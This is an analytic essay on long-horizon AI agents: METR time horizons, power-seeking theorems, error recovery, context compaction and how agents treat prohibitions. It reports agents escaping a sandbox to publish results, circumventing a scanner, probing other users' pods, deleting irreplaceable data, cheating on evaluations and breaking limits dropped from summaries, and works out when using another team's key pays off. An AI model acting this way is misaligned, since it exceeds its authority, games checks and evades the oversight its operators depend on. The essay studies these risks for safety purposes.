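METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of completing every two-hour task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

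These hours of human work also can't be converted into a number of steps that an agent plans ahead. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, which an agent can do one fix at a time. The tasks are also self-contained and well specified, so they probably give an agent few opportunities to build up resources for later.

Time horizons have become hard to measure precisely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports METR estimates of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for the later Claude Mythos Preview. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used, so only the 12-hour estimate is in the range it considers reliable.

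In November 2026, METR published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an article in The Information, which reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The figure is best treated as approximate because the account is second-hand.

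The estimates also depend on METR's choices. When METR (2026) replaced its tasks and testing software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models hadn't changed. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it treated attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If METR counts such runs as successes, the measured horizon includes skill at cheating.

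Some critics think even a clean measurement would mislead. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart measures performance on benchmarks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, which is messier. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar gap within METR's own new tests, where models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

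If Naam is right, agents are less likely to succeed at long unauthorised schemes, such as running a business under a false name, because these would also be messy work. His objection applies much less to an agent that copies a key from a file, which takes one command.

### When a detour pays

How much foresight an agent needs before a resource becomes worth getting is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose a job takes N steps at the agent's normal speed. The agent can first spend k steps getting a resource, such as a second machine, that raises its speed by a fraction g. The job then takes k + N/(1 + g) steps in total, which is fewer than N only if

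N > k(1 + g)/g.

If getting the machine takes five steps and makes the agent 20% faster, the threshold is 5 × 1.2/0.2, or 30 steps, and a job of that length takes 30 steps with or without the machine. If the agent got the machine first, a 12-step job would take 15 steps and a 60-step job would take 55.

The planning horizon has to pass the same threshold. Suppose an agent maximizes the work it gets done in the next 20 steps. Getting the machine takes 5 of those steps, and in the remaining 15 the agent would do only 18 steps' worth of work at the higher speed, compared with 20 without the machine. So it doesn't get the machine. It will make the same choice at every later step, even if the job is 1,000 steps long and the machine would have cut it to about 838.

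The threshold falls quickly as k shrinks. If an access key is in a configuration file and using it takes a tenth of a step, the threshold drops from 30 steps to 0.6, so almost any agent that looks ahead at all would gain time by using it. A short planning horizon therefore protects mainly against slow ways of getting resources and hardly reduces the risk from exposed keys.

A deadline changes the calculation because finishing early may have no value. An agent with a 60-step job due in 80 steps gains nothing by using the machine to finish in 55. If the job is due in 57 steps, the agent can only finish on time by using the machine. If the work is open-ended and the agent does as much as it can before the deadline, the threshold applies to the time remaining. With fewer than 30 steps left, the agent would get less done by stopping to fetch the machine.

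A fixed budget of steps works like a deadline, but a budget in money can remove the incentive to rent a faster setup. Suppose a setup 20% faster costs 20% more per step. The job then costs the same to run at either speed, and the steps spent arranging the rental add to the total. An agent that cares only about staying within budget therefore has no reason to rent the faster setup, however long the job is. But another team's credits don't come out of its budget, so a cap on the agent's own spending can discourage a permitted purchase while making a forbidden one more attractive.

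The effect of a penalty depends on its form. If the agent expects a loss worth p steps, the threshold rises to (k + p)(1 + g)/g, so with g = 0.2 each step of expected loss adds six steps to the threshold. A 10% chance of losing 50 steps' work is an expected loss of five steps, which doubles the threshold to 60. A fixed penalty therefore stops deterring the agent once the job is long enough.

For long jobs, throwing out work done with stolen resources deters more reliably than a fixed penalty, because the loss grows with the job. If discovery at the end means redoing the entire job at normal speed, a 10% chance of discovery raises the threshold to 75 steps. If the chance is one in six or more, the detour isn't worthwhile for a job of any length.

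All these calculations assume an agent that values speed and weighs any penalty against the time it would save. An agent that won't use another team's key at all doesn't need to make them.

### Power and the discount factor

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what can be proved about an agent without knowing its goal. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state. Later rewards are discounted by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value when γ is 0.5, and about nine tenths when γ is 0.99.

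The discount factor, γ, is the closest thing in this theory to a planning horizon. If the work in the machine example never ran out and every unit earned the same reward, the five-step detour would increase the total discounted reward only if γ were above about 0.964, which is roughly equivalent to a horizon of 28 steps.

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s (the capitals are theirs) as

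POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal agent would collect from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent can't control it. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has a lot of POWER if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

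A small example shows the effect of the discount factor. An agent stands at a fork where the left corridor leads to one room and the right corridor leads to a choice of three. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there forever. Each corridor and room has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. The left corridor has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the right corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

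As γ approaches 1, the agent spends so long in its final room that the corridor rewards stop mattering, so it heads for the best room. Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best and three of them are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. As γ approaches 0, the agent cares only about which corridor has the higher reward, and the probability falls to 1/2. When γ is 0.5, the probability is 67.5%. The bias towards having more options therefore comes entirely from rewards beyond the next step.

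Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't require independent rewards. If going left is strictly better under some reward function, then going right becomes strictly better when we swap the rewards of the two corridors and swap the reward of the left room with that of one room on the right. This pairs each arrangement of rewards that favours left with one that favours right, so at least half of the arrangements that favour one side favour right. Turner and colleagues prove this for any discount factor, in environments where the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after the other and the agent can't reach either set of options any other way.

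They prove a broader result for agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time (γ = 1). Such agents tend not to end up in any given state if they could settle in others instead. If shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, most arrangements of rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

The results rest on four main assumptions:

- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent knows which one it is in;
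- the agent acts optimally;
- the environment has the required symmetry, so that one set of options contains a copy of another;
- "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, however likely a developer would be to produce it.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits, noting that real agents usually can't observe everything and rarely act optimally, and that designers try to choose good rewards. The theorems also don't prove that agents accumulate resources, which Turner and colleagues only conjecture for γ close to 1.

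The action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one for most goals, either. In one of the paper's examples, an action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and an alternative leads to one with 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. POWER averages how well the agent could do across reward functions, so a few very good outcomes can raise it without making the action best for most of them.

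They also point out that an agent may be unable to use its options. Some choice of lottery ticket would win, but it seems wrong to say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER based on what the agent knows how to do. This version rises as the agent learns about its environment. Under this definition, administrator rights give little power to an agent that can't work out what to do with them.

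In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour. They showed that similar results hold for any procedure that chooses according to the expected utility of outcomes, and for many others. The results depend on being able to redirect the procedure towards different outcomes by changing its goal, since a larger set of options then offers more outcomes to redirect it towards.

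### Does the theorem apply to trained agents?

Thorstad objects to counting possible goals, and he also argues that the theorem supports the wrong premise. It concerns whether an agent would avoid shutdown, but the argument for catastrophe needs agents that seek power over humanity. An agent with more POWER is only better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and those could include saving whales. This is a fair criticism of inferring catastrophe from the theorem. The gap is narrower for small-scale acquisition, but it remains, because an agent can have more states to choose from without having acquired a second machine.

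One of Thorstad's objections replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Accepting this conclusion would provide an easy solution to the problem of agents that resist shutdown. One could reply that a sensible agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that means giving up the practice of counting states, which was the original reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

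This is a strong objection because the number of states that represent shutdown depends on who draws the diagram. It doesn't affect the machine example, which starts from an assigned job and doesn't count goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney makes the related argument that results based on substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give only limited support to a thesis about wide ranges of goals and environments.

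Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, respond to the objection that training doesn't pick goals at random from all possible goals. They consider only goals compatible with training, meaning reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. For example, researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fit that training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

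Krakovna and Kramar then consider a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never tested the rewards of the states the agent can reach from there, so rearranging those rewards leaves the goal compatible with training. They assume that the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can revisit some other states repeatedly. If n such states are worth enough after discounting, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each set of rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown. That is 75% for three such states and 90% for nine.

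The discount factor, γ, determines which states count as alternatives to shutdown. A state the agent can stay in counts only if γ is above about 0.84 when the agent can first reach it on the eleventh step, or above about 0.97 when it can first reach it on the 101st. A more far-sighted agent therefore has more alternatives to shutdown, and a larger share of its possible goals favours avoiding shutdown.

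The extension answers part of Thorstad's criticism, because it concerns goals that fit the training. But it still assumes that training picks among those goals at random. Thorstad's reply about the old lady applies again, because a developer's methods may make some goals far more likely than others. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among their simplifying assumptions, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all.

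They also assume that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. That seems a poor description of a coding agent at a command line, where much of what it sees will be familiar. The assumption of repeated rewards doesn't fit the flood model well either, since an agent that cares only about delivering the model gets no further reward after hour thirty. The result applies better to an agent with an open-ended assignment, such as keeping a website running or increasing a company's revenue.

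### What a week of training teaches

The length of training episodes might settle what goals training produces, even if the theorems can't. Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, agreed in an interview with 80,000 Hours that developers could easily train models to be deceptive by accident. But he argued that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, won't use year-long attempts, and suggested "a week or a month at most". The natural prediction is therefore that a model learns to seize whatever raises its score by the end of that period. Taking over the world would need a goal with a much longer horizon.

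Wiblin's summary of the episode gives a shorter limit, with reinforcement learning running "over a week at most" for now. The difference affects how long the argument will hold, because Shah, when speaking, already allowed for training episodes about four times as long.

Shah's claim is about what to expect by default, and he doesn't claim to rule out longer-term goals. He says that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones, and that he knows of no argument against this. His claim is reasonable, since training directly rewards only what affects the score. But it is harder to say what a model will do once a task runs longer than its training episodes, because nothing in those episodes would have taught it to ignore outcomes beyond a certain point.

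Training episodes will probably get longer, but more slowly than the runs models carry out after training. OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that long-running models may act autonomously over hours, days or even weeks, but a model that works for weeks may have trained on much shorter episodes. Developers have a reason to lengthen episodes, since practice on long tasks should make models better at them. They also have a reason to keep episodes short, because a month-long attempt takes a month to produce a final score. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm.

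A more serious problem with taking reassurance from Shah's argument is that a week is long enough for an agent to acquire resources on a small scale. An agent may take thousands of actions in a week, far more than the 30 steps after which a second machine becomes worth acquiring. A model that has learned to get the best score by the end of the week can use another team's credits to do so. Shah predicts that such a model will take opportunities to cheat for reward, and he says that even aligned models will pursue convergent subgoals. While his argument gives a reason to doubt that training produces ambitions lasting years, it gives almost no reason to doubt that training produces agents that take over a nearby machine without permission.

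### Proposals to limit the horizon

In *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma, Lindner and colleagues, including Shah, (2025) propose shortening the horizon over which training rewards an agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. If taking a second key at hour fourteen leads to a better score at hour thirty, training makes the agent more likely to take keys. MONA gives each action credit only for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of whether it looks like a good step. The overseer can look ahead, so the agent can still learn to take actions that have later benefits, provided the overseer understands why they would.

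One test of MONA used a simple grid world in which an agent earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the run after one box. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push in more. With MONA, it pushed in only one box, as its designers wanted, because blocking the camera brought no immediate reward and the overseer had no reason to approve of it.

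In the flood model example, this training would reward the agent for saving the run every twenty minutes, because an overseer can see the point of it. It would also reward asking for more quota. It would reward taking the second key only if the overseer approved of taking keys, not because the key saves time later. The overseer's judgment is needed as well as a shorter horizon, because a found key pays off within a step or two. If the agent gets its reward in the same step as it uses the key, only the overseer's disapproval discourages it from using the key.

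MONA requires a person or another model to judge individual steps, and the agent can't learn long-term strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognise. Ordinary training can find a strange early move that turns out to win the game, but MONA would discourage that move if it looked like a mistake. This may matter little for routine office work, but it could matter a great deal for research, where people want agents to find things they wouldn't have thought of. A company that used MONA might also fall behind one that didn't.

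In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and colleagues define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to make plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long time horizon. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would have an incentive to secure its rewards by stopping people from interfering. They don't think testing can solve the problem, because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, and a test that gave it a real chance to take control would itself be dangerous. They therefore recommend that governments control the resources needed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and forbid developers to build them.

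The main attraction of a ban is that nobody has to detect bad intentions in a system that may be hiding them. But a ban would also forbid well-behaved agents, including those that could help in areas such as drug development or engineering, where useful plans are long. How much would be lost depends on the capability threshold governments set. A high threshold would still allow today's office agents, but it would do nothing about stolen cloud credits. A threshold low enough to cover those agents would forbid a large part of what companies now sell.

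How well a limit on "horizon" could be enforced depends on which of the term's four meanings it uses. An inspector can't read an agent's planning horizon from its code. METR's time horizon can be measured, up to a point, but a limit on it would penalise competence at long tasks whether or not an agent plans ahead. Training episode length is in the developer's records, and limiting it would come closest to targeting what Cohen and colleagues want to prevent, though a model might still apply what it learned in short episodes to long-term tasks. Run length is the easiest to check and probably the easiest to get around, since an operator can end a session after eight hours and start another that reads the same notes file.

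## Failure recovery

A thirty-hour job can take hundreds of steps, and an agent that gave up at its first error would rarely finish one, however far ahead it planned. Suppose a job has n steps, the agent gets each step right with probability p, and it notices and repairs an error with probability r. A step then goes wrong for good with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), so the agent finishes the whole job with probability

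(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))^n.

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.98 and a task has n = 100 steps, an agent that never repairs an error finishes about 13% of the time, and one that repairs 80% of its errors finishes about 67% of the time. Repairing those errors has the same effect as making only a fifth as many. It also increases the length of task that the agent has an even chance of finishing from about 34 steps to about 173.

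The formula also applies to tasks that nobody assigned. Installing a copy of a model on a rented server takes a long series of steps, and a higher r would have helped the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested in 2023 with that task as much as with permitted work.

Measured repair rates are below 80%, at least for models from 2025 and early 2026. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 records of agents using desktop programs and websites and found 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in a set of tasks that mixed desktop and browser work, and 32.8% in a set that was all on the web. With p and n as before, agents with those repair rates would finish about 40% and 26% of their jobs. Different models did the two sets, so the kind of work isn't the only reason for the gap.

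### Do errors lead to more errors?

The formula assumes that every step carries the same risk, whatever happened earlier. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, made a similar assumption about METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length. The 50% time horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR estimated 15.

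Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from mistakes. The curve alone can't show that agents recover poorly, because an agent that gets 2% of steps wrong and fixes 80% of those errors has the same curve as one that gets 0.4% wrong and fixes none.

Gus Hamilton later fitted the data with a Weibull distribution, which has an extra number, k, for how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reported in February 2026, Hamilton's estimate was below 1 for every model, and Ord accepted that his own constant-hazard model was probably wrong. The estimates for agents cluster around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length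 t is 0.5 to the power (t/T)^k. For a horizon of ten hours, that gives the following:

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

If Hamilton is right, agents are less likely to succeed at short jobs than Ord's first model implied, and more likely to succeed at jobs far beyond their 50% horizon. A 20% success rate is too low for most businesses, but it would be enough for an unauthorised scheme that many agents attempt or that one agent can attempt repeatedly.

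The percentages at both ends are uncertain. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that their estimates of the task length an agent can finish 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. METR's data also compare tasks of different lengths, so they don't directly show how the hazard changes during a single run. A falling hazard could arise because an agent is better suited to some tasks than others. Ord raised this possibility for humans of differing ability, and it seems just as plausible for tasks of differing difficulty.

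*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tracked accuracy within single runs. Language models received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running total. The task required no planning, and most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best in the main comparison dropped below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

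The researchers then altered the record of a model's earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors there were, the worse the model did at turn 100, even if it was a larger model. But Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering maintained their accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training may direct a model towards succeeding at the task rather than continuing the text in front of it. It may also help that these models no longer see their earlier reasoning.

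Agents on more realistic work still make errors in clusters. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, the agents got 3.0% of steps wrong when the previous step was correct and 40.4% when it was incorrect. The figures for computer use were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may reflect hard tasks, where an agent would make several errors in a row even if none caused the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about most of the evidence on the subject.

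Clustering also means that more runs have no errors, because errors are concentrated in runs where something has already gone wrong. At the software engineering rates, an agent would get about 4.8% of steps wrong over a long run. If those errors were independent, fewer than 1% of 100-step runs would be error-free, but with clustering about 5% are.

Wang and colleagues use a small model to show how recovery affects runs in which errors linger. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without recovery, about 10% of runs last 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of clearing the error, about 60% do. That agent eventually clears five out of six errors, and the simple formula with r = 5/6 also gives about 60%. So the formula can be a reasonable approximation even when repairs take a few steps.

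The feedback an agent gets often determines r. Rahman and colleagues counted a run as recovered if the agent solved the task after its first mistake. Agents recovered in 30.5% of runs that contained a mistake, with rates of 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. In 76% of cases, the software agents didn't notice the mistake through their own reasoning, but failing tests and error messages exposed it. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but couldn't fix them.

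Many unauthorised acts give an agent feedback as clear as the result of a software test. The agent can tell at once whether a login worked or a rented server is responding, so it can try one approach after another. Good recovery therefore probably helps an agent more with getting past a barrier than with a long deception, where feedback is slower and vaguer.

### Faults and prohibitions

When the flood-model agent reaches its quota at hour fourteen, the refusal arrives as a line of text, as a report of a crashed server would. The people in charge would want the agent to recover from a crash, because that is a technical failure. But the quota may be a deliberate prohibition, and the right response to a prohibition is to stop, ask, or find a route that respects the limit.

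The text of an error message often doesn't show whether the cause is an oversight or a deliberate restriction. "Permission denied" can mean that a colleague forgot to share a file or that the agent isn't supposed to read it. An account may have no credits left because someone forgot to add more or because someone set a spending limit. A new employee would have the same difficulty, but would usually know whom to ask and would expect to be blamed for guessing wrong.

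Training that rewards only completion gives an agent no reason to learn the difference between a prohibition and any other obstacle. In an invented example, an agent gets 98% of its steps right and gets past 80% of the obstacles it meets on the rest, and one obstacle in ten is a prohibition. The agent finishes 67% of its 100-step jobs if it treats prohibitions like other obstacles, but only 57% if it abandons the job at every prohibition. Training would therefore favour treating them like other obstacles, although the agent would then override at least one prohibition in about 15% of runs that went the full 100 steps. The same holds for other numbers whenever overriding a prohibition helps to finish the job and the reward doesn't penalise it. Wang and colleagues likewise note that when training rewards completion, avoiding harmful steps can be left to checks made while the agent is running.

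An agent can also respond to an ordinary fault with a fix it had no authority to make. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run, and the benchmark scored the task as solved. Their safety audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, 75% of them irreversible. None was necessary for the task, which suggests that the agents had acceptable alternatives.

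An action can also be forbidden without being blocked. For example, a key in a configuration file can work even though the agent isn't allowed to use it, with nothing on the screen to say so. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) presents a benchmark that deliberately leaves forbidden actions technically possible, because being able to delete a file doesn't mean having permission to delete it.

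Retrying can make an agent acquire resources unintentionally even when no rule is involved. If an agent rents a server and the confirmation gets lost, it may rent a second one and never learn about the first. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a naive retry after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. Letting an agent return to a saved state doesn't solve this. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentRewind* that such a system raised success rates on long tasks, but it can restore only the agent's context and the environment under its control. A server already rented elsewhere keeps running, and Wang and colleagues warn that a restored agent may repeat a payment.

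Some evidence suggests that agents respect a prohibition when they can recognise it as one. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to check the free disk space on a server with working login details. Every agent stopped when the server displayed a notice denying them access, and every agent completed the task when there was no notice. When the prompt claimed that the agent had authorisation, GPT-4o stopped only 20% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code still stopped every time.

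That is a good argument for writing refusals that name the rule and the person who can change it. But the task was tiny, and the agents lost almost nothing by stopping. An agent fourteen hours into a job has much more completed work that depends on the next step.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The main evidence that agents persist against prohibitions as they do against faults comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It describes a general-purpose model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods and that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, OpenAI saw behaviour that its tests before deployment had missed. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other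 systems. This model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one test, the model found a significant improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, got around the restrictions on outside access, and published the result. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

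The model may have first tried to post to GitHub because it chose wrongly between two conflicting instructions. This explanation is weaker for what it did later in the hour, because the block was good evidence of which instruction OpenAI meant it to follow.

Earlier models may not have been any more willing to respect the restriction. OpenAI says they were less persistent and didn't find weaknesses, so some may have stopped only because they ran out of ideas. If so, the new model differed mainly in how long it kept going, which can greatly increase the chance of getting past a barrier. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A sandbox may therefore have seemed secure only because the agents tested in it soon gave up.

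The published result then spread. OpenAI quickly closed the contest entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the same contest. The model found the original entry and built on it. The harm was slight because the entry contained only a better way to train a small model. But an artefact from one company's sandbox had reached another company's agent, and deleting the original could no longer undo that.

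Another case is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. While working on a problem, the model saw that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. An automatic scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model then circumvented it. The model wrote, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. It had evidently recognised the restriction, so a clearer notice might not have stopped it. Because it stated its purpose openly, anyone following its output at the time had a chance to intervene.

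### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, partly by improving its memory for instructions on long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, because a sequence of actions can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. Finally, OpenAI made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

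The monitor targets the right problem, because a single retry looks the same whether the agent is trying to get past a fault or a prohibition, but the difference is visible after an hour of retries against a block on outside access. Its weak point is that the user can then tell the model to carry on, and the user is often the person who most wants the task finished. If the agent is trying to get into somebody else's machine, the user may also lack the authority to approve it.

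To test the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that all those they missed were low severity. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

One of the missed cases is a small example of attempted resource acquisition. When the model found that a resource it expected was missing, it began exploring and, without a good reason, logged into other running pods (units of computing on a shared cluster) in its owner's part of the cluster. It also tried to enter pods belonging to other employees and failed, though not because of its own restraint. Searching for a missing resource is ordinary failure recovery, but here it led the model to try to access other people's pods without anyone suggesting it.

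These results are hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't say how many situations it replayed, how many actions the safeguards caught, or how often they interrupted harmless work. It also decided for itself which misses were of low severity. It acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour, so some of the improvement could be chance. Press coverage did not add an independent check. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, for example, relied on OpenAI's post to describe the incidents.

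The admissions in OpenAI's post are more credible than its reassurances, because a company has reasons to present its remedies as successful. OpenAI had little to gain from inventing a model that escaped its sandbox, although a story about a very persistent model may be good advertising. The incidents are good evidence that this behaviour occurs, but they don't show how often, because OpenAI doesn't say in how many sessions the model met a restriction and stopped.

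The claim of no serious circumvention is also narrow, covering one model in limited internal use. In the same month, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment in September. A monitor that pauses a session and alerts the user would need some adapting for training runs, which may have no user watching.

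## Memory and tool use

An agent can reuse a workaround it found hours earlier only if some record of it survives. The most immediate record is the working context, which holds the instructions, the model's own earlier messages and the output of its tools. When this text nears the model's length limit, the scaffold shortens it, a step developers call context compaction. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), the agent either selects part of the text or summarises it, and the model then receives only the shortened version.

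In most scaffolds the model writes the summary itself. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work across such breaks, asks for a handoff to "another agent" with the progress so far, the constraints, the next steps and any critical data. The summaries in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which concerns agents that operate desktop and web programs, also record failed work so that the agent needn't repeat it in a later context. Losses can build up because each summary is based on the previous one. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that a summary is the agent's only record of the steps it replaced.

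Information saved in files lasts longer than information held only in the model's context. *Agents of Chaos* describes OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold for personal assistants that keeps daily logs and a file of long-term facts. The model can search both, and the scaffold prompts it to save anything important just before its context is compacted. Several agents can also read the same store, such as a chat channel, a shared document or a message board like the one OpenAI's agents built.

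| Kind of memory | How long it lasts | What an agent can carry forward in it |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | Until it fills up or the session ends | The exact wording of its aim and limits, and everything recent |
| Summary | Until the next summary replaces it | The aim, partial results, next steps and whichever limits the model restated |
| The agent's own files | Until someone deletes them | Results, login details and lessons from failed attempts |
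| Shared store | Until nobody reads it any more | Another agent's results, login details and workarounds |

With the last two kinds of memory, an agent can collect a key in one session and use it in another, which makes a long unauthorised plan possible. The same files can hold the rule against using the key, so memory can raise or lower the risk depending on what is kept in it.

### What summaries leave out

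Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how often rules are lost when an agent's history is summarized. In one of their benchmarks, an agent gets a program that it can run but not inspect, and has to write its own version. The task prompt forbids copying the original, using the internet, and submitting anything derived from the original. The scaffold replaces the whole history, including the task prompt, with a summary, so a rule is kept only if the model restates it. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth.

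About a third of the rules were left after ten summaries. If every summary had dropped a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would have been left, so a rule that gets into the first summary seems fairly likely to stay, although large differences between models may explain some of this. The GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run at the lowest compaction threshold in the study, so ten is not an extreme number.

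The loss barely showed in the agents' scores. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compacting early or late made no measurable difference to performance. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but it has nowhere to reread the rules. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as they dropped specifications of what to build. An instruction to stay out of another team's account is the kind that gets dropped more often, and a developer who watched only the scores might never notice it was missing.

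A model might respect a limit out of general good sense even if its summary omits that limit. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Missing Boundary*. They gave five models simulated jobs, such as sorting a mailbox or moving a dataset, and always included a permitted option. They varied the urgency of the job, whether the summary omitted the limits, and whether a forbidden action would work if the model tried it.

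When the summary omitted the limits and a forbidden action would work, agents overstepped them in 55% of runs across six kinds of job, and in 62% across ten others. When the researchers restored the limits, the rate across those ten kinds of job fell to zero, although the forbidden action would still have worked. Summarising did no harm in itself, since in a separate comparison agents never overstepped the limits when their summary kept them, but did so in 87% of runs when it left them out.

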